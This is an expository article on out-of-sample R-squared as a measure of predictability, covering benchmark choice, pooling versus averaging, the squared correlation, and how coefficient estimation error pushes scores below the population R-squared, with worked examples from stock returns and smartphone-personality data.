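# Out-of-sample R-squared as a measure of predictability

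## What does an out-of-sample R-squared measure?

Out-of-sample R-squared scores a numerical forecasting model by comparing its squared errors with those of a much simpler forecast, such as the past average, on data not used to fit the model. Economists use it to test whether anything predicts stock returns. Social scientists use it to see how well survey answers or phone records predict people's lives and personalities. Hydrologists apply the same formula to river flow and call it Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. On average, the score understates how predictable an outcome is, though readers often take it as a measure of predictability.

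### From squared errors to a score

A forecast here is a single number for an outcome that the forecaster has not yet seen. Its error is the outcome minus the forecast. Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out, and gives one large error more weight than several small ones. The average of the squared errors is the mean squared error, or MSE. An MSE is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the outcome varies, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) point out in *The out-of-sample R²*. An MSE of 4 would be respectable for forecasts of tomorrow's temperature in degrees but poor for forecasts of the number of children in a family.

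R-squared removes the MSE's unit by dividing the MSE by a quantity in the same unit. The familiar in-sample R-squared is one minus the ratio of the model's MSE to the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. For an ordinary regression it lies between 0 and 1, and people read it as the share of variation that the model explains. Its drawback is that it scores the model on the same observations used to fit it.

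Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in the training sample. Some of the variation in the outcomes is chance, and least squares cannot separate it from the rest. The coefficients therefore adapt to both, and the model fits the training sample better than it will fit new cases. Each extra predictor lets the model fit more of the chance variation. Regressing 101 observations of pure noise on 20 columns of random numbers, for example, gives an in-sample R-squared of 0.20 on average. Once the model has as many free coefficients as there are observations, it can usually fit every outcome exactly.

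In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) reanalyses data that Stachl and colleagues collected to see whether smartphone behaviour predicts personality. The data include 1,821 measures of phone use, and Tipton uses the records of 620 people. A least-squares model that predicts sociability from all the measures has an in-sample R-squared of 1.00. For people left out of the fitting, its predictions are far worse than simply using the average.

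Hence the second set of data. The n observations used to fit the model form the training sample, and the m observations used to score it form the evaluation sample. On the evaluation sample the score is

R²_OOS = 1 − (sum of squared model errors) / (sum of squared benchmark errors)

where the benchmark is the simple forecast that the model has to beat. The choice of benchmark can change the answer a good deal, but the past average is the usual one. A value of 1 means that every forecast was exactly right. At 0 the model did precisely as well as the benchmark, and a positive value in between is the fraction of the benchmark's squared error that the model removed. A negative value means that the benchmark would have done better. There is no lower limit, since forecasts can be as bad as one likes.

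Four outcomes are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose they are 2, 0, 3 and −1, and the benchmark forecast is always 1.

| Outcome | Benchmark forecast | Squared error | Model forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | 10 | | 5 |

The model's squared errors sum to 5 and the benchmark's to 10, so R²_OOS = 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. The model's forecasts are still not close to the outcomes, since they miss the last two by 1.5 each. The score is good because the benchmark misses those two by 2 each. If the model's forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 were swapped, each would be on the wrong side of the benchmark. The squared errors would then sum to 17, and R²_OOS would be 1 − 17/10 = −0.7.

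Predicting in the wrong direction is not the only way to get a negative value. Hawinkel and colleagues list three possible causes: the predictors may contain too little information about the outcome, the training sample may be too small to fit the model accurately, or the model may be the wrong kind for the task. The score alone is not enough to identify which of these is responsible.

### Where the unseen data come from

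The simplest method is to split the data once, fitting the model on one part and scoring its forecasts on the rest. With time series, the data used for fitting must come first, because a forecaster in March cannot use data from April. In finance, papers claiming that a variable could forecast the return on stocks over safe assets had typically relied on in-sample regressions. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal and Welch, 2004) tested the same variables out of sample.

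Forecasters usually refit the model as they move forward through the data. With an expanding window, each refit uses all the data up to that date. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, forecast stock returns this way, re-estimating both the regression and the average return that serves as the benchmark, with at least twenty years of data each time. *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026) uses the same method to forecast gaps between interest rates in different currencies that exchange-rate contracts ought to close. Its first model uses the first three years of the sample to forecast 2011. The next adds 2011 to the training data and forecasts 2012, and so on to 2025. The R-squared over all the forecasts together is 0.503.

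A rolling window keeps the training sample at a fixed length instead. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) fits each model to 400 observations, forecasts the next one, then drops the oldest observation, adds the newest and fits again, which yields 487 forecasts. Dropping old data helps if the relation between predictors and outcome has changed, but because the training sample never grows, the coefficients stay as noisy at the end as they were at the start. The R²_OOS from an expanding window is harder to interpret because it combines the performance of models fitted to small training samples with that of models fitted to large ones.

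When the cases have no natural order, as with people or plants, researchers more often use cross-validation. They divide the data at random into, say, ten equal parts, called folds, then fit the model to nine of them and forecast the tenth. They repeat this until they have forecast every fold, so each observation's forecast comes from a model fitted without it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single observation. Cross-validation makes good use of scarce data, but each model is fitted to slightly fewer cases than are available. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that cross-validation therefore tends to overstate somewhat the error of a model fitted to the full sample.

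### Three quantities that share the name

To see what any of these procedures estimates, suppose the four outcomes in the table come from a process with one signal, which is up half the time and down half the time. The outcome averages 1.5 when the signal is up and 0.5 when it is down. Random noise with a variance of 1.25 is added to these averages. The overall mean is 1, the same as the benchmark.

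The signal moves the expected outcome by 0.5 to either side of the mean, which contributes a variance of 0.25. Adding the noise brings the total variance to 1.5. A forecaster who knew the two true averages would therefore explain 0.25/1.5, or about 17%, of the variation. This is the population R-squared, R²_pop. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, call it the "infeasible" R-squared, since only a forecaster who knew the true relation could attain it. It does not depend on the sample size, but it does depend on which predictors are available, and a second useful signal would raise it.

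In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the two averages. Suppose the training sample has ten cases, five with the signal up and five with it down, and the forecaster uses the average outcome in each group. Each outcome has a noise variance of 1.25, so an average of five has an error variance of 1.25/5 = 0.25. This error adds to the noise in new outcomes, making the expected MSE 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, the same as the benchmark's. The R²_OOS is therefore zero when averaged over many training samples of ten and scored on a very large number of new cases. With fifty training cases, 25 in each group, the expected MSE falls to 1.30 and the average R²_OOS rises to 0.13.

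That average is the expected out-of-sample R-squared. It describes a method at a given training size rather than the signal alone, which was equally informative at ten cases and at fifty. Hawinkel and colleagues formally define the out-of-sample R-squared as this quantity, averaging the squared errors over all possible training samples of size n before taking the ratio.

The R-squared that papers report is the value realised in one evaluation sample. In the table, the model's forecasts of 1.5 and 0.5 equal the true averages. Its population R-squared is 0.17, but its realised R-squared is 0.5 because the noise pushed all four outcomes further in the direction of the signal. Four outcomes is a very small sample, but the gap between a realised value and its expectation narrows only gradually as m grows, and with weak predictors it can be much larger than the quantity the researcher wants to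 measure.

For least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training samples from the same population, rather than the error of the model the researcher has just fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that if the relation is linear and the noise is normally distributed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the predictor values. A researcher whose training sample happened to yield unusually bad coefficients could not tell this from the cross-validated error. This does little harm in a study of predictability, where the method's average error is closer to what the researcher wants to measure, but it is a real limitation for someone about to deploy one specific model.

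### Forecasting skill and predictability

In the ten-case example, the expected R²_OOS is zero even though the signal is related to the outcome, because forecasting with the two estimated averages does no better or worse, on average, than forecasting 1 every time. The central difficulty with out-of-sample R-squared is that it can be a fair measure of how well a fitted method forecasts and still be a downward-biased measure of how predictable the outcome is.

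The bias is an average, so a lucky evaluation sample can still push a single value above the population R-squared, as in the table. A model fitted to limited data has a lower expected out-of-sample R-squared than the perfectly informed forecaster because its coefficients contain errors. The size of this gap depends mainly on the number of predictors and the size of the training sample.

Researchers now typically test whether a set of variables predicts something by training a machine-learning model and scoring it on new data, and they often conclude from a poor score that there is little or nothing to predict. Chen and colleagues argue that this inference regularly misleads them, and that it can fail badly in models with very many parameters, even when the sample is large. Guo and Wachter reach a similar view from much simpler regressions with one predictor each, arguing that a poor out-of-sample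 record need not mean that a variable is useless.

A fitted model can predict badly even when its predictors are informative. In Tipton's phone data, least squares with 100 of the behavioural measures as predictors had an R²_OOS of −0.171, which is worse than guessing the average for everybody. Yet Tipton estimated from the same data that those 100 measures explain between 7% and 20% of the variation in sociability in the population.

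Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero to reduce noise in them, did better. With all 1,821 measures it reached an R²_OOS of 0.088, against an estimated population share of about 22%. The 22% is less certain, with a 95% interval from 13% to 32%, and it assumes that the predictive information is spread thinly over many measures instead of concentrated in a few. Tipton comments that "both numbers are correct" and measure different things. The 22% describes how closely phone use and sociability are related, and the 0.088 is how much of that 22% a study of 620 people could recover with this method. With more participants, R²_OOS would rise toward the population share even if the relationship between phone use and sociability stayed the same.

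## How is it computed, and how much depends on the benchmark?

Researchers rarely disagree about the numerator of the ratio in R²_OOS, which is the model's squared errors. The denominator depends on which benchmark they choose, and at least five are in common use.

### One set of forecasts, five benchmarks

Suppose the four outcomes from before arrived in the order 2, 0, 3 and −1, after ten training outcomes that averaged 1, the last of which was also 1. The squared errors of the earlier forecasts, 1.5 and 0.5, sum to 5.

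| Benchmark | Its four forecasts | Sum of squared benchmark errors | R²_OOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the evaluation sample | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the training sample | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all earlier outcomes | 1, 1.09, 1, 1.15 | 10.83 | 0.54 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14 | 0.64 |
| Last value (no change) | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 30 | 0.83 |

Changing the benchmark from 1 to 0 raises the score from 0.50 to 1 − 5/14 = 0.64, although the model is unchanged.

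The first row is the ordinary in-sample formula with new data put into it. No real forecaster could have used this benchmark, because the mean of the evaluation sample is unknown until all the outcomes are in. It is also the hardest constant to beat. For any constant forecast c and m outcomes with mean ȳ,

Σ(y − c)² = Σ(y − ȳ)² + m(ȳ − c)²

so every other constant has a larger sum of squared errors. In the table, zero gives 10 + 4 × 1² = 14. The advantage is considerable when m is small. Four independent outcomes have an expected sum of squares of three variances around their own mean, but four variances around the true mean. A forecaster who knew the true mean and forecast it every time would therefore have expected squared errors a third larger than the benchmark's.

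Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, used both kinds of mean as benchmarks for a panel of 93 quarterly series, most of them rankings of American firms by how much they invest. The main results use each series' mean over the four quarters of the test year. Against that benchmark, a model with separate components for different groups of series scores 0.677 and a model with one structure for all of them scores 0.630, a difference of 0.047. Against the training mean, the scores are 0.528 and 0.461, a difference of 0.067.

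Roshka's explanation for the wider gain, a larger denominator, cannot be right, because a larger denominator would have narrowed the gain and raised both scores. The denominator implied by the reported numbers is about 31% smaller, yet no constant forecast can have a smaller total squared error than the evaluation-sample mean. The two calculations probably differ in something besides the mean, but a reader can't tell what from the scores alone.

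### The benchmark has estimation error too

Hawinkel and colleagues define R²_OOS as a comparison of two models fitted to the same n observations. One is the model under study, and the other is a null model that ignores the predictors and always forecasts the training mean.

The null model's error has two parts. A new outcome differs from the true mean with variance σ², and the average of n training outcomes misses the true mean by an error with variance σ²/n. The new outcome is independent of the training sample, so the variances add up:

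expected squared error of the null model = σ² + σ²/n = ((n + 1)/n) × σ²

To estimate out-of-sample R-squared, Hawinkel and colleagues propose dividing the model's cross-validated MSE by (n + 1)/n times the sample variance of the outcomes, then subtracting the result from one. The factor (n + 1)/n adds the error of estimating a mean from limited data to the benchmark, because the model's MSE already includes that error.

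How much this matters depends on n. Tipton uses leave-one-out cross-validation and divides by the squared distances from the mean of all n outcomes, including the one left out. Under that convention, predicting each outcome with the average of the other n − 1 outcomes gives an R-squared of 1 − (n/(n − 1))², which is −0.23 with ten people and −0.003 with 620. With the (n + 1)/n factor in the denominator, the ten-person R-squared is −0.01. It is not exactly zero because each average uses nine outcomes instead of ten. The difference is negligible for Tipton's phone data but not for a study of thirty patients. For stock returns, a true R-squared of 1% would be a good result, so a term of size 1/n can matter even with several years of monthly data.

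With time series, the usual practice is to update the benchmark along with the model. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, gave the version that most of finance now uses:

R²_OOS = 1 − Σ(r_t − r̂_t)² / Σ(r_t − r̄_t)²

Here r_t is the stock market's return in month t, r̂_t is the forecast from a regression that uses data up to month t − 1, and r̄_t is the average return up to month t − 1. An investor could have computed both forecasts at the time.

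The forecast and the benchmark need not use equally long records, though. Campbell and Thompson average returns back to 1871, even when the predictor starts much later. Their data on the ratio of companies' book value to market value begin in 1926, so the first forecast from that ratio uses 20 years of data, while the benchmark uses 75. They acknowledge that this gives the benchmark an advantage, but keep it because a real investor would also have had the longer record. That is a fair test of whether an investor could have beaten the average, but as a measure of how predictable returns are, it puts the forecast at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the predictor.

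### When zero is the better benchmark

The historical mean is a poor benchmark for single stocks. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) compare machine-learning methods for forecasting American stock returns and score them against a forecast of zero. They argue that a single stock's average past return is so noisy that it forecasts worse than zero, which makes it too easy to beat. When they used the historical mean instead, the monthly R²_OOS of every method rose by roughly three percentage points. Their best model scored about 0.4% against zero, so the score depended much more on the benchmark than on the model.

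The null model's error formula shows when to expect this. If the true mean return is μ, a forecast of zero has an expected squared error of σ² + μ², against σ² + σ²/n for the historical mean. The historical mean is better only when n is larger than (σ/μ)². For a stock whose monthly return over safe assets averages 0.8% with a standard deviation of 15%, the historical mean needs about 350 months of data, or 29 years, to match a forecast of zero. With only 30 months of history, forecasting zero every month has an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.03 against the historical mean, which matches Gu, Kelly and Xiu's three percentage points even though the forecast uses no information.

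A stock index is much less volatile than its members. If its monthly return averages 0.6% with a standard deviation of 4.5%, the historical mean becomes a better forecast than zero in under five years. The historical mean should therefore be the tougher benchmark for portfolios, and *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) found that scores for 17 industry portfolios were generally lower against it than against zero. So neither benchmark is always the stricter one. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) notes that the custom in finance is to use zero for individual stocks and the historical mean for the market index, which is sensible.

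### Series that trend or persist

Using the last value as the benchmark gave the highest score in the table because those four outcomes change a lot from one to the next. When outcomes are independent of each other, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 2σ², twice that of forecasting the true mean. *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) therefore warns against the no-change forecast for series that change a lot at every step.

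If a series keeps returning to a fixed mean, and the correlation between one value and the next is ρ, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 2(1 − ρ)σ², where σ² is the variance of the series. Forecasting the mean has an expected squared error of σ², so the no-change forecast is better when ρ is above 0.5. In Roshka's panel, the correlation from one quarter to the next averages 0.60 for the firms and 0.88 for the macroeconomic series. Repeating last quarter's value would therefore give an R-squared against the long-run mean of about 0.20 for the firms and 0.76 for the macro series, without any model. When Roshka forecast the change since the last quarter instead of the level, the R-squared was 0.047. Much of the high R-squared for levels arises because firms that invest heavily in one quarter usually do so in the next.

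The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that a forecast of no change is then the best possible, and that one cannot judge a more complex model without comparing it with that forecast. Any mean is very easy to beat, because a random walk moves away from its past values and has no tendency to return to them.

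Suppose each step of a random walk has a variance of 1, the training sample covers 240 months and the evaluation sample covers the next 60. The no-change forecast has an expected squared error of 1. In the evaluation sample, the average squared distance is about 10 from that sample's own mean and about 110 from the training mean. The no-change forecast therefore has an R-squared of roughly 0.90 against the evaluation mean and 0.99 against the training mean, even though nobody can predict the series' changes. A steady upward trend has the same effect, because the average of past values soon lies far below the current value.

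Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, checked how often this would mislead people. Each simulation fitted ten standard models to the first four-fifths of a 300-month random-walk target and tested them on the rest. The current value was among the predictors, so the models could learn to repeat it. Reporting the best of the ten gave a high R-squared in over 90% of the data sets, although by construction no model could beat a forecast of no change. Gogas's software instead compares the model with either the last value or the training mean, whichever did better on the training data. Combined with a significance test and a minimum improvement, this rule led to a false success in at most 1% of cases. It seems a good default when the persistence of a series is not known in advance.

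A benchmark can also isolate what particular predictors add. *Electricity Market Predictability* forecasts daily wholesale prices in Singapore from 619 predictors, one of which is the latest price. To measure how much the other 618 contribute, it scores the models against the last price and a simple regression on the last price, as well as against zero and the historical mean. The last-price and zero benchmarks make the same forecast, because an unchanged price means a return of zero. Their scores differ only because one sums squared errors in prices, which gives expensive days more weight, and the other sums squared errors in percentage changes.

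### Why it is not the squared correlation

Many studies report the correlation between forecasts and outcomes instead, and readers square it to get an R-squared. Squaring the correlation gives the correct R-squared for a least-squares regression scored on its own training sample, but the result can be badly wrong on new data. Here are four sets of forecasts for the same four outcomes, scored against the benchmark of 1.

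| Forecast for the outcomes 2 and 3 | Forecast for the outcomes 0 and −1 | Squared correlation | Calibration slope | R²_OOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −3 | −0.7 |

The squared correlation is 0.9 in every row, including the last, which swaps the forecasts of the first row. It depends only on how close the forecasts and outcomes lie to a straight line, whereas squared errors also depend on which line it is.

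The calibration slope measures this. It is the slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts, and at 1 the outcomes rise by one unit, on average, whenever the forecasts do. In the third row it is 0.5. The forecasts there differ by 6 and the outcomes by only 3 on average, so the forecasts are too spread out, and the overshoot cancels all the benefit of getting the direction right. In the first row the forecasts are too timid for these particular outcomes. (Over many outcomes their slope would be 1, since they are the true averages.)

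For least squares with leave-one-out cross-validation, Tipton derives how far apart the two measures should be on average. If C is the calibration slope,

(expected correlation)² − expected R²_OOS ≈ ((n × R²_pop − 1)/(n − 1)) × (1 − C)²/C

The first factor is close to the population R-squared unless n is small. The second is zero when C is 1 and grows as the slope moves away from 1. At C = 0.5, the slope at which the expected R²_OOS is zero, the second factor is one half. So if the predictors explain 20% of the variation in the population, a fitted model can have a squared correlation of 0.10 (a correlation of about 0.32) and still predict no better than the average. Two teams with identical forecasts could therefore publish different results, one a correlation of 0.32 and the other an R²_OOS of 0, and only the first would sound like a success.

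The two agree in the training sample because least squares picks the coefficients that make the slope exactly 1 there. The slope can differ from 1 in new cases, and coefficients fitted partly to noise make the forecasts too spread out. Ridge regression largely avoids this by shrinking the coefficients. With the penalty Tipton recommends, if the expected R²_OOS is not negative, the expected gap between the two is at most 1/(2n), or under 0.001 for 620 people.

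Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error, such as adding 10 to every forecast. *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026) describes the squared correlation as the R-squared one would get after the best possible linear correction of the forecasts. The task was to predict how active genes are in particular types of cell from measurements of mixed tissue. The median squared correlation was 0.232, while the median R-squared was −0.012. The correction behind the 0.232 uses the test outcomes, so no forecaster could have made it in advance. In a related test, the researchers fitted the correction on one group of donors and scored it on another. This raised the median R-squared from 0.006 to 0.139, still well below what the correlation suggested.

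R²_OOS therefore cannot exceed the squared correlation when the benchmark is the evaluation-sample mean, but it can with weaker benchmarks. For example, the forecasts in the second row reach 1 − 1/14 = 0.93 against a benchmark of zero. Correlation is still useful when only the ranking matters, as when a plant breeder wants to pick the most promising tenth of the seedlings. Someone who has to act on the forecast value itself also needs the scale to be right.

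### One score for many series

When there are many series or several folds, researchers also have to decide how to combine the results. They can pool the errors, which means summing the model's squared errors across all series or folds, doing the same for the benchmark, and computing one R-squared from the two totals. Or they can compute a separate R-squared for each series or fold and take the mean.

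The pooled and average scores can differ in sign. Suppose that on a volatile series the model's squared errors sum to 50 and the benchmark's to 100, while on a quiet series the sums are 2 and 1. The separate scores are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. The pooled score is 1 − 52/101 = 0.49, because pooling gives most of the weight to the volatile series. Averaging weights the two scores equally, so an increase of 1 in squared error on the quiet series outweighs a reduction of 50 on the volatile one.

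Pooling cross-validation folds appears to work better than averaging over them. Hawinkel and colleagues simulated data sets of 20 to 100 observations with one predictor and found that the pooled estimate was unbiased. Averaging over folds, with each fold's own mean as the benchmark, gave estimates that varied widely and were far too low in small samples, and some of the bias remained at 100 observations. When a 20-observation sample is split into ten folds, each fold has only two observations. If their outcomes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the fold's R-squared can be very negative. The other folds cannot offset this, because R-squared is never above 1. Averaging with the training mean as the benchmark gave much more stable estimates, but they were still too low when the signal was weak.

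For separate series or years, the choice between pooling and averaging depends more on the question. Gu, Kelly and Xiu pool over all stocks and months. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) also uses zero as its benchmark for stock returns, but computes one R-squared per calendar year and averages the 23 years with equal weights, so a calm year counts as much as a year with a crash. The two studies' scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though they share a benchmark. In Roshka's panel, the better model's scores for the four groups of series range from 0.449 to 0.808. Their average, weighted by the number of series, is 0.646, while the score for the full panel is 0.677.

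A single figure of either kind can hide wide variation between stocks. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) used foreign signals to forecast the returns of S&P 500 stocks, and reports the whole distribution of scores. With random forests, a method that averages many decision trees, only 21.6% of the stocks had a positive R²_OOS in an average quarter, but the stock at the 90th percentile scored 2.6% and the one at the 99th scored 8.4%. Some of these high scores must be luck, since the best of 500 noisy scores will look good whatever the model.

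Pooling series can inflate R-squared if the benchmark is one grand mean for all of them. Suppose two series each have a variance of 1, one with a mean of 10 and the other with a mean of 20. Forecasting each series' own mean gives an R-squared of 0.96 against the grand mean of 15, though it contains no information about when either series will go up or down. For correlations across many targets, the order of squaring and averaging also matters. If two genes have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, squaring the average gives 0.25, but averaging the squares gives 0.41.

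### What a report has to state

An out-of-sample R² of 0.6 is close to meaningless on its own. At a minimum, the reader needs to know the benchmark forecast and the data used to compute it, because "the mean" can mean at least three different numbers. Researchers should also state whether the target was a level or a change, the sizes of the training and evaluation samples, whether the model and benchmark were refitted during evaluation, and whether the score is pooled or averaged. If the figure is a squared correlation, they should say so and give the calibration slope.

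The most useful thing to publish costs one extra line: the MSE of the model next to the MSEs of two or three benchmarks, all on the same evaluation sample. For a pooled score, anyone can then switch from one benchmark to another with

1 − R²_new = (1 − R²_old) × (MSE of old benchmark / MSE of new benchmark)

In the four-outcome example, changing the benchmark from 1 to 0 reduces the ratio of the model's squared error to the benchmark's from 0.5 to 0.5 × 10/14 = 0.36, so the R-squared in the table is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. For a persistent series, the published benchmarks should always include the last observed value.

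## Why does estimation error push it below the population R-squared?

Errors in a fitted model's coefficients carry over into every forecast it makes. For linear regression, the resulting shortfall from the population R-squared follows from a few lines of algebra.

### Noise and estimation error

Suppose that each outcome is y = f(x) + e. Here f(x) is the forecast of someone who knows the true relation between the predictors x and the outcome, and e is noise with variance σ_e². The fitted model forecasts f̂(x) instead, so its error on a new case is

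y − f̂(x) = e + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages zero, because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the noise in the training sample. That leaves

expected MSE = σ_e² + average of [f(x) − f̂(x)]²

No forecaster can avoid σ_e² with these predictors. The other term is the estimation error, and since it is a square it can only make the forecasts worse. If the outcome's total variance is σ_y² and the benchmark forecasts the true mean, then

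expected R²_OOS ≈ R²_pop − (estimation error / σ_y²)

The relation is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. In the earlier example with ten training cases, both terms on the right were 0.25/1.5, so the expected R²_OOS was zero.

If the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, the bracket also contains an error that more data will not remove. The results below are for linear models of the right form, so the error in the bracket comes only from the limited training sample.

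### What each coefficient adds

In a regression with an intercept and p uncorrelated predictors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate of each coefficient from n training cases has an error variance of about σ_e²/n. A forecast multiplies the error in each slope by the predictor's value, whose square averages 1, so each slope adds about σ_e²/n to the expected squared error. The intercept adds the same amount, for a total of about (p + 1)σ_e²/n.

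Each predictor adds the same amount of estimation error, whatever the true size of its coefficient. Including a predictor lowers the expected MSE only if it explains more than σ_e²/n of the outcome's variance, so with few data, leaving out a variable that is truly related to the outcome can improve predictions.

The same result holds for correlated predictors, and the derivation uses leverage. A training case's leverage, h, is the amount by which its fitted value would rise if its own outcome were one unit higher. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, is high for cases with unusual predictor values, and sums to p + 1 over the training sample. Rohlfs (2022), in *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training*, shows that the expected squared error is (1 − h)σ_e² on a training case and (1 + h)σ_e² on a fresh outcome with the same predictor values, so the in-sample error is below σ_e² by the same amount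 that the out-of-sample error is above it.

The in-sample error is too small because each fitted value contains a fraction h of that case's own noise, which Rohlfs calls "forbidden knowledge". In the example with 101 observations of pure noise and 20 random predictors, the in-sample R-squared averaged 0.20. With fresh outcomes at the same predictor values, the expected R²_OOS against the training mean is about −0.20.

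New cases usually have new predictor values as well, which lowers the expected R²_OOS further. If a predictor happened to vary little in the training sample, its coefficient is imprecise. This does little harm in-sample, where the coefficient multiplies only small values, but a new case may have a large value that magnifies the error. For normally distributed predictors, this lowers the expected R²_OOS in the noise example from −0.20 to about −0.25.

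### One predictor and the 1/t rule

Guo and Wachter work out the case that matters most in finance, a regression of next month's stock return on one predictor, fitted to t months of data. The predictor drifts back toward a fixed mean, and its shocks are unrelated to the noise in returns. Leaving out terms that shrink with the square of t, they find

expected MSE of the model ≈ σ_e² + 2σ_e²/t

expected MSE of the past average ≈ σ_y² + σ_y²/t

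The model has two coefficients, an intercept and a slope, and each adds σ_e²/t. The benchmark has only a mean to estimate, which adds σ_y²/t. For stock returns σ_y² and σ_e² are almost equal, since hardly any of the variation is predictable. The benchmark's estimation error therefore cancels about half of the model's, leaving

expected R²_OOS ≈ R²_pop − 1/t

With p predictors and a long training sample, the same reasoning gives a shortfall of roughly p/t. If the benchmark required no estimation, such as a forecast of zero when the true mean is zero, the intercept's error would not cancel, and the shortfall with one predictor would be 2/t.

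A shortfall of 1/t sounds negligible, but R²_pop is tiny here too. With 240 months of training data the shortfall is 0.42 percentage points, and with 1,000 months it is still 0.10. A researcher who starts forecasting after 240 months and refits on an expanding window until month 1,000 has an average shortfall of

ln(1000/240)/760 ≈ 0.0019

or 0.19 percentage points. (The average training length is 620 months, which would suggest 0.16, but the short early samples do more than their share of the damage.) With a rolling window of 240 months, the shortfall would stay at 0.42 points to the end.

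For 46 published predictors of the American stock market, Guo and Wachter estimate an average population R-squared of 0.14%. If that is right, the expected R²_OOS over such an expanding window is about −0.05%, even though the average predictor contains real information. Raising the expected R²_OOS to zero would take about 714 months of training data, or 60 years. Switching from monthly to daily data doesn't solve the problem, because a slow-moving predictor explains a much smaller share of daily returns than of monthly ones.

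Guo and Wachter also simulated 1,000 histories in which returns depended on all 46 predictors. The first row below uses series as long as the real ones, and the other rows use longer series. Each figure is the median across histories of the average for the 46 predictors.

| Length of data | In-sample R-squared | R²_OOS |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality | 0.29% | −0.22% |
| 2 times | 0.21% | −0.09% |
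| 5 times | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| 10 times | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| 30 times | 0.13% | 0.10% |

The predictors are equally informative in every row. As the amount of data increases, the two measures approach the same value, one from above and the other from below. When the forecasts used the true slopes and only the averages had to be estimated, R²_OOS was already 0.11% with the original amount of data. Guo and Wachter call the result with five times the data comfortably positive, which overstates a value of 0.009%.

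Campbell and Thompson (2005), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, found that a variable that genuinely predicts returns with a stable coefficient is still quite likely to forecast poorly for a long period.

The 1/t rule probably understates the shortfall for the most persistent predictors, because the terms it leaves out are not always small. Suppose the correlation between one month's value and the next is 0.98, which is realistic for the ratio of dividends to prices. Putting that and t = 240 into the expression in Guo and Wachter's proof gives a shortfall of about 1/175, or 0.57 percentage points instead of 0.42. Such a slow-moving predictor completes only a few swings in twenty years, so 240 months of data contain less information about its slope than they would for a less persistent predictor.

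Zevallos and Rubesam (2026) treat forecasts over time more generally in *Finite-sample properties of the Campbell and Thompson out-of-sample R²*. According to Tipton, they derive the expected R²_OOS under rolling and expanding windows for forecasts of the stock market's return over safe assets. She notes that they approximate the average ratio as she does, but do not examine the effect of uneven leverage.

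### Many predictors and uneven leverage

The approximation (p + 1)/n is too low when the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of the sample. Tipton gives a more accurate formula for least squares with leave-one-out cross-validation. Leaving a case out of the fit raises the estimation error of its forecast from hσ_e² to

(h/(1 − h)) × σ_e²

because the model loses the observation that had told it most about cases of that kind. If every case has the same leverage, (p + 1)/n, this comes to (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) times σ_e². With 100 people and 10 predictors that is 11/89 = 0.12, not much above the simple approximation of 0.11. With 90 predictors it is 91/9, or about 10, where the simple approximation gives 0.91.

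Uneven leverage makes the estimation error larger still. The ratio h/(1 − h) is 1 at a leverage of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a handful of unusual cases can dominate the average. Tipton summarises this in a design factor, D*, which is the estimation error under even leverage divided by the actual estimation error. It equals 1 when leverage is perfectly even and falls toward 0 as leverage becomes concentrated. It can be calculated from the predictors alone, before anyone has measured an outcome. The full formula is

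expected R²_OOS ≈ (nψ − 1)/(n − 1)

ψ = R²_pop − (1 − R²_pop)(p + 1) / ((n − p − 1)D*)

Here ψ is the population R-squared minus the ratio of the estimation error to the outcome's variance. The other terms are a small correction because Tipton's benchmark is the mean of all n outcomes.

Suppose a study has 100 people and 10 predictors that explain 20% of the variation in the population. With even leverage, the estimation error is 0.8 × 11/89 = 0.099, so ψ is 0.101 and the expected R²_OOS is (10.1 − 1)/99 = 0.09, less than half the population R². If D* is 0.75, the estimation error rises to 0.132 and the expected R²_OOS falls to 0.06.

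Setting the formula to zero gives the break-even R-squared, the population R-squared at which the fitted model is expected to do exactly as well as the benchmark:

break-even R-squared = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (p + 1) / ((p + 1) + (n − p − 1)D*)

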